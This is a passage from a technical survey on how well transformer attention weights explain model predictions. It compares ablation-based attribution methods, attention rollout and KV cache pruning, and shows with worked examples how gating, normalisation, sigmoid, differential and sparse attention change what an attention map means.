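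By 2023, two of the opponents, Jain and Wiegreffe, had largely come to agree. They say that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately, and that attention in recurrent networks can be faithful under certain conditions. They had also worked together on a model that first uses thresholded attention to select an explanation and then classifies.

They regard attention as no longer very useful for explaining a transformer's individual predictions, though still important for understanding how transformers work. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers of 40 heads, so a text of 100 tokens produces 160,000 rows of attention weights, whereas a BiLSTM classifier produces one. Kadem and Zheng (2026) take a similar view of attention maps in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. A map can suggest a hypothesis about what a model uses, but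 testing it requires changing the model and measuring the effect.

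## How well do attention weights predict the effect of removing text?

If a word matters to a language model's answer, removing that word should make the answer less likely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence this way, as do most recent tests of attention weights. The 2019 experiments included such a test, but mostly on recurrent networks with one weight per word. Llama-3.1-8B, used in several of the newer tests, has 1,024 attention heads, so getting one number per word requires deciding how to combine their weights.

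### Measuring the effect

Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the text in place but hide the chosen tokens, by setting all attention to them to zero in every layer and head. They then compute how probable the model's original answer still is:

drop = log P(answer | full text) − log P(answer | text without the hidden tokens)

A drop of 0.69 in the answer's natural log-probability means the answer has become half as likely. A method for ranking tokens is judged by hiding its five highest-ranked tokens together. A larger drop means a better ranking.

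Hiding a token also raises the weights of all the others, because softmax rescales them. For a single head, Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the exact shift in the output:

Δ = αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ) × (o − ṽⱼ)

Suppose the classifier from the previous section turns its total t into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). With all three tokens visible, the probability is 0.65.

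| Token removed | Weight | Length of the shift in output | Probability of "positive" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The weights correctly rank the tokens by how far the output moves when each is removed. Setting token 1's value to zero, as in the removal test of contribution weights, would move the output by only 0.13. Hiding the token moves the output much further, because the other two tokens then share all the weight. But the weights don't correctly rank the tokens by how much they support the answer, since the answer becomes more likely without token 1.

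A second measure covers the scores of all tokens, not just the top few. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide many random sets of tokens, predict the effect of each set by adding up its tokens' scores, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. For the three single removals in the table, the rank correlation between weight and drop is −0.5. Adding up scores assumes that effects are additive, which fails when a text repeats itself. If the answer appears twice, hiding either copy alone may change nothing even though hiding both badly damages the model's prediction.

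Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use two measures. Disruption is the probability of the correct next token after they remove the highest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability after they remove everything except those tokens, so higher is better. They compute both for a growing number of tokens, and the total score is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve.

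### Tracing weights through many layers

Earlier layers mix information between positions, so a head in layer 20 that attends to "road" may be collecting information that came from "chicken". Removing "chicken" would then change what the head collects, even if the head's weight on "chicken" was zero.

The best-known attempt to trace this is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It treats each layer's result as half new material from attention and half the vector that was already there, then multiplies the layers together:

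Âˡ = 0.5 Aˡ + 0.5 I
R = Âᴸ … Â² Â¹

Here Aˡ is the attention map of layer l, usually an average over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping its own vector. The multiplication adds up all the paths from one position to another, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* illustrates with a two-layer example. If two layers both had the running example's attention map, token 1's share of the third position would be

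0.333 × 1 + 0.122 × 0.366 + 0.545 × 0.333 = 0.559

The three products are the paths through positions 1, 2 and 3. With more layers of the same kind, the shares become lopsided:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.122 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.144 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

When rollout is applied to a left-to-right model, any share that reaches the first position stays there, because that position can attend only to itself. An attention sink on the first token makes shares collect there in fewer layers. Among the remaining tokens, rollout tends to favour early ones, because their positions have fewer tokens to attend to and keep more of their own weight. BERT has no causal mask, so shares do not get stuck at any position in this way.

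Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Its even split between attention and the residual connection is a guess, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the vector after a BERT attention layer came from other positions.

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with the effect of blanking out tokens. Rollout has done much worse in later tests on language models. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, joined a passage from a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and checked which passage each method favoured. Rollout came last of ten methods on all four models, with scores between −0.39 and −0.52, meaning it favoured the story. The story always came first, so a bias towards early tokens would produce this result.

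The other scores in that comparison are hard to use. The measure cannot exceed 1 by definition, but the published table includes values up to 5.10. The measure also tests whether a method finds the relevant passage, not whether the method predicts the effect of removing that passage.

### One coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues start from the observation that some heads predict the effect of removing text much better than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, generates an answer from a report on an American football game. The answer is that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, and that he made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gives high weights to exactly those three numbers in the report. Two other heads give high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. A plain average counts all three heads equally.

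Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head and scores a piece of text as

score = Σₕ θₕ × (attention of head h from the answer to that piece)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. For each head, AT2 adds up the weights on the tokens in the piece and averages over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran 32 ablations on each, hiding each token with probability one half. They started with equal coefficients, which give the plain average, and adjusted them to maximise the correlation between the scores and the measured effects. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

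They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and on questions about supplied documents. They also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, tracing its final answers back to its earlier reasoning text. For comparison, they fitted a separate linear model to each example, using 32 to 256 ablations. AT2 performed about as well as these linear models with much less computation, and it beat both gradients and the plain average throughout. The plain average did particularly poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

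The learned coefficients suggest a reason. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are mostly in the middle layers, so an average over all layers includes many heads that carry little information about influence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the large coefficients are spread more evenly across layers.

The coefficients also carried over to new material. Training on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training on the task, and coefficients learned from single tokens worked for whole sentences. On HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages that are mixed in with several distractors, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers. It helped more than selecting passages by average attention or by a separate linear model fitted with 32 ablations.

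This is strong evidence that attention weights contain the information needed to predict the effect of removing text. It doesn't justify reading importance off an attention heatmap, because AT2 learns from ablations how much weight to give each head. A large coefficient also doesn't prove that a head causes the effect, since the head may attend to the same tokens as other heads that do cause it.

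In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to four models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions and learned to predict the effect of hiding them. The learned combination reached average rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.72, while plain averaging reached only 0.40 or 0.41.

Even the lower figure overstates how well plain averaging predicts the effect, since random scores reached about 0.30. Positive scores, even random ones, always predict a larger effect when more regions are hidden, which is usually correct. If that explains the 0.30, plain averaging adds only about 0.1 to what counting the hidden regions would give.

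The coefficients transferred less well here than in AT2's tests. On one of the models, coefficients trained on a single type of task, such as mathematics, reached 0.70 to 0.74 on that type and 0.53 to 0.65 on others. Training on a mixture of types removed most of this drop. Which heads are informative therefore depends partly on the type of task.

### When a plain average works

Jantsch and colleagues report a case in which uncalibrated attention does very well. They compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three datasets: Known 1000, short factual statements that the model completes from memory; SQuAD, questions about a supplied paragraph; and IMDb, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Attention here means the weights from the last token of the prompt. Integrated gradients is the saliency method from the previous section that averages gradients along a path. Their own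 method, LTP, starts from the correct next token and works backwards through the model, taking account of both the values that heads move and the shifts in their attention. These are the totals, where higher is better:

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
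| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

On SQuAD, mean attention comes within 2.4 points of LTP and beats integrated gradients by almost 11. Its disruption score is slightly better than LTP's (17.1 against 17.7), so it is at least as good at finding the tokens whose removal harms performance most. Rollout, which is meant to improve on raw attention, does far worse on all three datasets.

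Part of the explanation is which tokens were ranked. On SQuAD, Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the supporting paragraph, so an attention sink on the opening marker can't rank first. On Known 1000, they excluded special tokens, which has the same effect.

How well attention weights predict the effect of removing text also depends on the task. The SQuAD answers are at most two words long and appear in the paragraph. When the model is about to copy such an answer, heads at the last token attend to it, and removing it leaves nothing to copy. On Known 1000 the answer isn't in the text, so the model has to recall it, presumably with the help of feed-forward networks and computation at earlier positions, which the last token's attention weights don't measure.

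The evidence in a film review is spread over many words. Removing tokens in random order gave a disruption of 84 and a recovery of 86 on IMDb, compared with 51 and 52 on SQuAD, so the model's prediction on a review stays the same even after many words are removed. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish praise from complaints.

The results vary between models too:

| Model and dataset | Mean attention | Integrated gradients | Rollout | LTP |
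|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQuAD | 27.9 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SQuAD | 79.9 | 8.6 | 22.3 | 81.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SQuAD | 55.2 | 47.3 | 28.9 | 62.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, IMDb | 31.9 | 15.9 | −27.8 | 26.3 |

Mean attention comes second to LTP on SQuAD in every model, so that result is fairly solid. The IMDb result is not solid, because mean attention beats LTP there for Llama-2, although Jantsch and colleagues write that the other models reproduce the same ordering. Their IMDb scores are also inconsistent. LTP scores 30.2 in the main comparison and 38.3 in a later analysis with apparently the same settings, so differences of a few points on that dataset mean little.

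The SQuAD result is compatible with the failure on Phi-3.5-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a different model and averaged attention over whole sentences of an answer, such as a line in a news summary. Different words in a sentence can depend on different parts of the text. Predicting the first token of a two-word answer is about the easiest case for attention.

### Changing the weights directly

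If large weights on the right evidence produced right answers, increasing those weights should make the answers more accurate. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) tried this in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, using Google's flan-t5-small on questions that require facts from several passages. They built a graph of the concepts in the passages and used it to add a learned bias to the attention scores in two layers, hoping to steer attention towards the concepts needed for the answer.

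The learned bias changed none of the 200 answers, although the attention maps made it look successful. Pairs of tokens linked to the needed concepts got 2.76 times as much attention as pairs linked to distracting ones, and the ratio was above 1 for all 197 questions where it could be computed. But the ratio was still 2.76 with the bias switched off. The model already gave more attention to those tokens, partly because they tend to be close together. The bias averaged 0.002, while the scores had a standard deviation of 4.30.

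Making the bias larger did not help:

| Bias multiplied by | Answers changed | F1 | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.188 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.188 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.190 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 122 | 0.157 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 136 | 0.111 | 2.45 |

The bias never raised the ratio, so this doesn't test what would happen if the model attended more to the right evidence. But it shows how easily an attention map can seem to confirm that a mechanism works, and Duggal and colleagues recommend repeating every such measurement with the mechanism turned off. The unmodified model favoured the needed concepts on every question but got only 13 per cent of the answers exactly right.

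### Discarding tokens with low weights

Some memory-saving methods rank stored keys and values by attention weight and discard the lowest, which provides a practical test of how well the weights predict the effect of removal. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (Hwang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares such rankings with one based on the estimated change in the model's next-token probabilities. It estimates this change by computing how removing a token would shift each head's output, adding up the shifts, and converting the sum into a change in the probabilities. The estimate ignores how later layers would respond.

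These are scores for Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, and on RULER, a set of retrieval and aggregation tests, here with 16,000 tokens:

| Ranking based on | LongBench, 10% removed | LongBench, 90% removed | RULER, 10% removed | RULER, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight (SnapKV) | 45.8 | 29.5 | 74.0 | 28.8 |
| Change in attention output (CAOTE) | 46.3 | 37.8 | 74.3 | 40.6 |
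| Estimated change in prediction | 46.6 | 41.8 | 74.8 | 52.5 |
| Nothing removed | 47.3 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

When only a tenth of the entries must be removed, attention weights are nearly as good a guide as the alternatives. When nine-tenths must be removed, each measure that is a step closer to the model's prediction does much better than the one before. The methods also differ in other ways, such as how they divide the removals among layers, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

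The formula for Δ explains much of this pattern. If a token's weight is 0.001, removing it shifts the head's output by about a thousandth of the distance between the output and the token's projected value, which could matter only if that value were exceptionally distant. If the weight is 0.3, the shift could be large or close to zero, depending on the value. A low weight is therefore stronger evidence that a token is unimportant to a head than a high weight is that a token is important. Discarding 90 per cent of the entries means choosing among tokens with appreciable weights, where the weight is a less reliable guide to the effect of removal.

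Pruning is also a milder change than removing text. By the time a method discards a token's key and value, the model has processed the whole prompt, and other positions may already hold information from that token. A model that performs well after pruning might still fail if the same words had been left out of the prompt.

### Texts with missing words

A common objection to all these tests is that text with missing words is unlike the model's training data. A drop in probability could then be due to the unfamiliar input instead of the lost information. Attention sinks are the extreme case, because removing them ruins a model's predictions, and a naive removal test would therefore rank tokens without content as the most important in the text.

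The method of removing text matters. Jantsch and colleagues replace a token's embedding with zeros, an input that never occurs in ordinary text. They acknowledge this problem and compare LTP with a more natural intervention, which overwrites a component's activity with its activity from another run. The two methods shared 70 per cent of their top 20 heads. This is reassuring about the rankings of heads, but it doesn't test the rankings of words in their main comparison.

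The same objection applies to AT2's training, which hides each token with probability one half and so leaves many gaps in the text. But AT2's coefficients also predicted the effects of removing whole sentences well. This partly answers the objection, because a document with a few sentences missing is still fairly ordinary text.

Another solution is to replace words instead of removing them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model to rewrite parts of a text so that the result still reads naturally. The results on which explanation methods were faithful were consistent across different rewriting models, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. Naturalness mattered most for models that hadn't been trained on the task at hand, which is how people use most language models.

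Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the same place. For a response r and a prompt p, the score of the token at position j is

Aⱼ = log [ P(r | p) / Σₜ P(r | p with t at position j) P(t | rest of p) ]

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and weights each replacement by the probability the model assigns it, given the other tokens in the prompt. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.1 with any other. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 90 per cent likely, its score is log(0.8 / 0.73) = 0.09. At 10 per cent, the score is log(0.8 / 0.17) = 1.55.

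This score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, so a word that is easy to guess from the rest gets a low score, even if the model reads the information from that word and deleting it would do great damage. Both the score and the effect of deletion are valid measures, but comparing attention weights with each could give different results. Shilpika and colleagues tried their score on eight models but only seven prompts, and they did not test whether attention weights predict it.

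## How do changes to the attention mechanism change what its weights mean?

An attention weight of 0.4 can mean different things in two language models, because many recent models no longer compute attention exactly as the 2017 transformer did. Designers have changed the formula mostly to stabilise training or save memory, but each change also affects what an attention map means. It alters what raises a score, what the weights add up to, or which tokens the head compares.

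### Taking length out of the score

*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) rescales every query and key to length 1 before taking the dot product, which turns the dot product into a cosine. A learned scale c replaces the division by √d:

sᵢⱼ = c × cos(qᵢ, kⱼ)

The scale is necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without it no weight could be more than e² (about 7.4) times another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a key that matched the query perfectly would get a weight of only 0.007, even if the other 999 keys pointed in exactly the opposite direction.

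In the running example, the cosines are 1, 1 and 0. With c = 2, the scores are 2, 2 and 0, and the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Tokens 1 and 2 now have equal weights because their keys differ only in length.

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the language models that normalise queries and keys. *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) adds the image models Swin V2 and ViT-22B. Language models usually use RMSNorm, which scales each vector to length √d and then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. If all the gains are 1, the score is √d times the cosine of the angle between the query and key, so an example with d = 4 has a scale of 2.

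Unequal gains bring back some of what normalisation removed. A query of (√2, √2, 0, 0), at 45 degrees to all three keys, would give each token a weight of one third. A gain of 2 on the first entry of the keys would double the scores of tokens 1 and 2 and leave token 3's unchanged, so the weights would become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.11. The query would still be at 45 degrees to each original key, but agreement along the first axis would count more towards the score than agreement along the others. According to *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), all heads in a layer share these gains in common implementations. *nGPT* (2024) also normalises queries and keys and then multiplies them by a learned scale.

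The gains cannot restore differences in length between individual tokens, because every token gets the same gains. To test whether models use those differences, Tao and colleagues took small trained models with 190 million parameters and swapped the lengths of keys between texts, keeping each key's direction. The standard model's prediction loss rose by 0.188, or about 21 per cent higher perplexity. With normalised keys, the loss rose by 0.00012, which is close to zero almost by construction because normalised keys hardly differ in length. The standard model's larger rise shows that it uses information in key lengths, so its weights measure more than a match in direction.

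A model trained without this information seems to perform well enough. The 190-million-parameter model with normalisation had a lower validation loss than the standard one (4.10 against 4.19), and at 7 billion parameters the two were nearly equal (2.90 against 2.89). Tao and colleagues propose an alternative that computes queries and keys from sines and cosines of the token's vector, which reached 2.86 at the larger size. Swapping key lengths in a small version of this model raised the loss by 0.194, so interpreting its weights requires the same caution about length as interpreting standard ones.

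*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) normalises only the keys and omits the fixed scale, so each score is the query's length times the cosine. The weights in the running example are again 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, but a query twice as long would give 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The ranking of the tokens depends only on the angles, while the query's length still affects how sharply the weights favour the top-ranked tokens. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, a small model with this design classified 73.4 per cent of images correctly, against 72.6 per cent for standard attention and 71.6 to 72.5 per cent for three versions that normalise both vectors.

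Of these designs, QUEST's weights are the easiest to interpret, because within a row a larger weight means a smaller angle between query and key. But the query and key are still different projections, and in models with rotary position encoding the angle also depends on the distance between the tokens.

### One projection for queries and keys

A head that used the same projection for queries and keys would have symmetric scores (see the section on similarity). *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) adds that the score matrix would have no negative eigenvalues, so the score would be a kernel in the strict mathematical sense.

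Suppose the head in the running example used the keys as queries too. Token 3's query would be (0, 2, 0, 0), its scores would be 0, 0 and 2, and its weights would be 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so it would attend mostly to itself. The weights between two tokens would still differ by direction, because softmax normalises each row separately.

A head that uses the same projection for queries and keys can't express one-way relations. An induction head, for example, needs "Aunt" to score highly with "Sally" as the word that followed it, but a symmetric score would rate the reverse pairing just as highly. SS reports that earlier work by Kayyam and colleagues found this loss of direction in practice, but SS doesn't measure the effect of full sharing itself. Its experiments instead test a compromise in which each head uses its single projection for queries and the next head's projection for keys. This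 also halves the number of query and key parameters.

The compromise matched ordinary attention on news classification, where both scored 90.0 per cent with two layers. It was less reliable at recalling which value went with a given key. With 16 heads and eight pairs to remember, it was right 8 per cent of the time after 30,000 training steps, compared with 97 per cent for the ordinary model. With 32 heads and ten pairs, the ordinary model failed and the compromise averaged 64 per cent, though its results varied greatly between runs. Because its queries and keys come from different projections, its scores can again be asymmetric and negative, so there is no longer a reason to read them as similarities.

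### An extra term in the denominator

A head can also get permission to attend to nothing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add a learned term to the softmax denominator:

α̃ᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) + exp(b))

The number b acts as the score of an imaginary token whose value is zero. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Miller, who in 2023 proposed adding 1 to the denominator, which is the case b = 0. With b = 2, the denominator in the running example grows from 11.11 to 18.50. The weights become 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 0.60.

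Gollapudi and colleagues prove that this is the same as computing ordinary softmax weights and multiplying them all by a gate. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the ordinary softmax sum gives

α̃ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × σ(Lᵢ − b),  where Lᵢ = log Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, L is 2.41, so the gate is σ(0.41) = 0.60. The gate does not change the ratios between the tokens' weights or their relative contributions to the head's output.

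The sum of the row, however, now carries information. Ordinary softmax hides the overall level of the scores, but with the extra term, scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce weights that sum to less than 0.0001, so the map shows that the head is off. Anyone who knows b can even recover the original scores from the map:

sᵢⱼ = b + log(α̃ᵢⱼ / (1 − Σₘ α̃ᵢₘ))

For token 1 this gives 2 + log(0.40 / 0.40) = 2.

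Weights that sum to nearly 1 are weaker evidence of a good match in a long text, because many poor matches can add up. If 1,000 tokens all score −3 and b is 2, the weights still sum to 0.87. This helps explain why the extra term did little to reduce dilution in Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval model. With 10,000 documents, it raised accuracy on web search questions from 0.2 to only 2.5 per cent. The term scales the right and wrong documents' weights by the same factor, so it cannot improve the right document's share.

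The extra term may also not eliminate ordinary attention sinks. Bae and colleagues found that it lowered the first token's weight in their models, but that weight remained substantial.

### Gates that the map leaves out

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave softmax alone and put a gate after it. The head averages the values as usual and then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token's vector:

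rᵢ′ = rᵢ ⊙ σ(xᵢ W_G)

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and W_G is a learned matrix. A simpler version uses one number for the whole head. Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in a language model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token:

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
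| On the output, one per entry | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the output, one per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, same for every text | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The sink nearly vanishes when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can close almost completely. In Qiu and colleagues' figures, the weight on the first token falls by about a third with gates on the values or gates that all heads share, although they write that these gates don't reduce it.

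Sun and colleagues reproduced the main result in 7-billion-parameter models. Gates that depend on the current representation cut the share of heads with sinks from 46.0 per cent to 4.5 per cent when each entry had its own gate, and to 6.4 per cent when each head had one. Fixed gates left the share above 41 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink works as an improvised gate, which becomes unnecessary when the model has a built-in gate.

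Adding a gate is not enough to remove the large attention weight on the first token if training leaves the gate open. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models with about a million parameters. The first token's average weight was 31.6 per cent without the gate and 26.1 per cent with it. They call the comparison inconclusive because ungated runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent. Their gates were also more open than those in Qiu and colleagues' model, with an average value of 0.69 against 0.12.

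Some large models now use output gating. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) gives Qwen3-Next as an example, and Rizwan and colleagues give Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. The attention maps of such models look cleaner, but each row still sums to 1 and the gate is not shown. If a gate of 0.1 multiplies the whole output in the running example, the output shrinks from (0.36, 0.27) to (0.036, 0.027), but the attention weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

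With a separate gate for each entry, the map's ranking of the tokens can also be wrong. Gates of 0.1 and 1 change the output to (0.036, 0.27), and token 3 then supplies 98 per cent of the output with 9 per cent of the weight. Multiplying the row by a single correction factor can't fix this, because the gate scales the entries of each value by different amounts.

Gating therefore moves information about whether a head is active out of the attention map. In an ordinary model, a weight of 0.97 on the sink is a sign that the head may be nearly inactive. In a gated model, an inactive head can have a sharp, meaningful-looking map and a gate close to zero. An average over heads that ignores the gates counts this head as much as an active one. The gate's effect can be large. In a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kim and colleagues found that the gate kept only 4 to 5 per cent of the squared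 length of the attention output in the directions they examined.

Gates on the values are harder to allow for, because they act on each attended token separately. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, shows what they do to the weights. If token j's value has a gate gⱼ, the head's output is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ = Zᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ gⱼ / Zᵢ) vⱼ,  where Zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ gⱼ

When each token's value is multiplied by a gate, the head behaves as if it had a different set of weights that sum to 1 and then scaled its output by Z, the sum of each original weight times its gate. Suppose token 2 has a gate of 0.1 and the other two tokens have gates of 1. The effective weights are 0.85, 0.03 and 0.12, and Z is 0.78. Token 2's weight in the attention map is still about a quarter, even though the gate scales its value down to a tenth.

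Wang trained models of four sizes to separate the benefit of letting a head output nothing from that of filtering noise out of individual values. In the smallest models, with 10 million parameters, the extra softmax term lowered the loss by 0.019, and adding a value gate lowered it by another 0.004. At 350 million parameters the reductions were 0.010 and 0.009, though the 0.010 is uncertain because it varied a lot between the three training runs. If filtering keeps gaining in importance with size, the attention maps of larger models with value gates will omit more of what the heads do.

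### Scaling and shifting the weights

Bae and colleagues bring the scaling back into the weights. Their design multiplies each softmax weight by a factor a that depends on the current token, and adds a small correction:

wᵢⱼ = aᵢ αᵢⱼ + (ā − aᵢ) / N

Here ā is a running average of the factor during training and N is the length of the text. With a = 0.8, ā = 0.5 and N = 3, the weights in the running example become 0.43, 0.10 and −0.03. Token 3's weight is negative because the design subtracts the same 0.1 from every token's weight, and token 3's was below 0.1 before the subtraction. The negative sign doesn't mean that token 3's key opposes the query.

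In this example the weights sum to exactly ā, although Bae and colleagues describe the sum as adaptive. The correction cancels the factor whenever the current token can attend to all N tokens. Earlier positions can attend to fewer tokens, so the cancellation there is incomplete if N still counts the whole text. This may explain why the sums vary in Bae and colleagues' plots. A map of the final weights already includes the scaling, but both the factor and the correction must be applied to a map of the softmax weights.

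### Scoring each key on its own

Sigmoid attention applies the sigmoid function to each score separately and doesn't divide by a total, so a token's weight no longer depends on the other tokens' scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which sum to 2.11. Adding a copy of token 1 would leave all three weights unchanged, whereas it lowered token 1's weight under softmax.

A sigmoid weight thus depends on only one query and one key. A reader can recover the score from the weight alone, using s = log(α / (1 − α)). An unrelated key with a score of 0 gets a weight of 0.50, and a key with a score of −2 gets 0.12, so a reader can distinguish irrelevance from opposition. But an irrelevant token's weight looks large. A designer can lower it by subtracting a constant from every score, but a reader then has to know the constant to recover the original score.

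*Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* combines sigmoid attention with normalised queries and keys, in models that compute with complex numbers. An ordinary head with the same combination and a scale of 2 would give 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50 in the running example. Each weight is then a fixed function of one cosine, so it is about as close to a correlation coefficient as an attention weight can get. Weights can be compared between rows and between texts, as long as the head and its scale stay the same. Without normalisation, the paper's complex-valued models stayed at chance level on four tasks, with both sigmoid and softmax.

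ReLU attention, used in the necessity theorem's sink-free construction, gives weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0 in the example if the head divides by the number of visible tokens. A zero weight can mean either irrelevance or opposition, so ReLU distinguishes them less well than sigmoid does. The division also makes each weight shrink as the text grows, even though one token's score doesn't affect another's weight.

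### Subtracting a second map

Differential attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys, computes a softmax map from each, and subtracts a fraction λ of the second map from the first:

wᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ − λ βᵢⱼ

The subtraction is meant to cancel weight that both maps spread over irrelevant tokens. If the second map in the running example is uniform and λ is 0.5, the weights become 0.50, 0.08 and −0.08, which sum to 1 − λ, or 0.5.

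Token 3's weight is negative because its share in the first map, 0.09, is less than half its share in the second. The minus sign doesn't indicate a negative correlation, since token 3's key is still at a right angle to the query in the first map. A weight of zero would mean that the two terms cancel, which can happen even when a token has a large weight in both maps.

A negative weight also doesn't make a token unimportant to the output. The head now subtracts part of token 3's value, and its output becomes (0.06, −0.23). Token 3 supplies 94 per cent of that output, because the output points in almost exactly the opposite direction to token 3's value. Sorting the tokens by weight would put token 3 last, and sorting by absolute weight would put it level with token 2, which is still far too low for its contribution.

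### Zeros in sparse attention

Sparse attention saves computation by comparing each query with only some of the keys, such as those in a window of recent tokens or those an earlier step selected. The weights on these keys still sum to 1, and all other keys get a weight of exactly zero.

If the selection in the running example keeps tokens 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. If it keeps tokens 2 and 3, they are 0, 0.73 and 0.27. In the second case, token 1 is still the best match for the query, but its weight is 0 because the head never computed its score. The selected tokens' weights are also larger than they would be with full attention, so the two sets of weights aren't comparable.

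Other designs score every key and still produce zeros. Sparsemax replaces softmax with a function that returns the set of non-negative weights summing to 1 that is closest to the scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0 and 0. Here a zero means that the token's score was too low, relative to the others, to receive any weight. A reader needs to know whether a zero came from a low score or from a key that was never scored before concluding that the token was irrelevant.

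Selection can hide the right token. In one version of Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval model, layer 16 scores all the documents, and later layers can see only the 256 with the highest scores. With 10,000 documents, this selection kept the right one for 96.2 per cent of web search questions. For the other 3.8 per cent, the right document had zero weight in later layers because layer 16 had wrongly excluded it, and no later head could correct the mistake. Selection still raised accuracy from 0.2 to 18.8 per cent.

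### Linear attention has no map

Linear attention goes further and never compares a query with individual keys. It keeps a running table H of fixed size, to which each token adds the product of its key and value. The current query then reads from the table:

Hᵢ = Dᵢ Hᵢ₋₁ + kᵢᵀ vᵢ,  rᵢ = qᵢ Hᵢ

The matrix D makes older entries fade, at a rate that can differ for each entry of the keys. If nothing fades, multiplying out gives

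rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ

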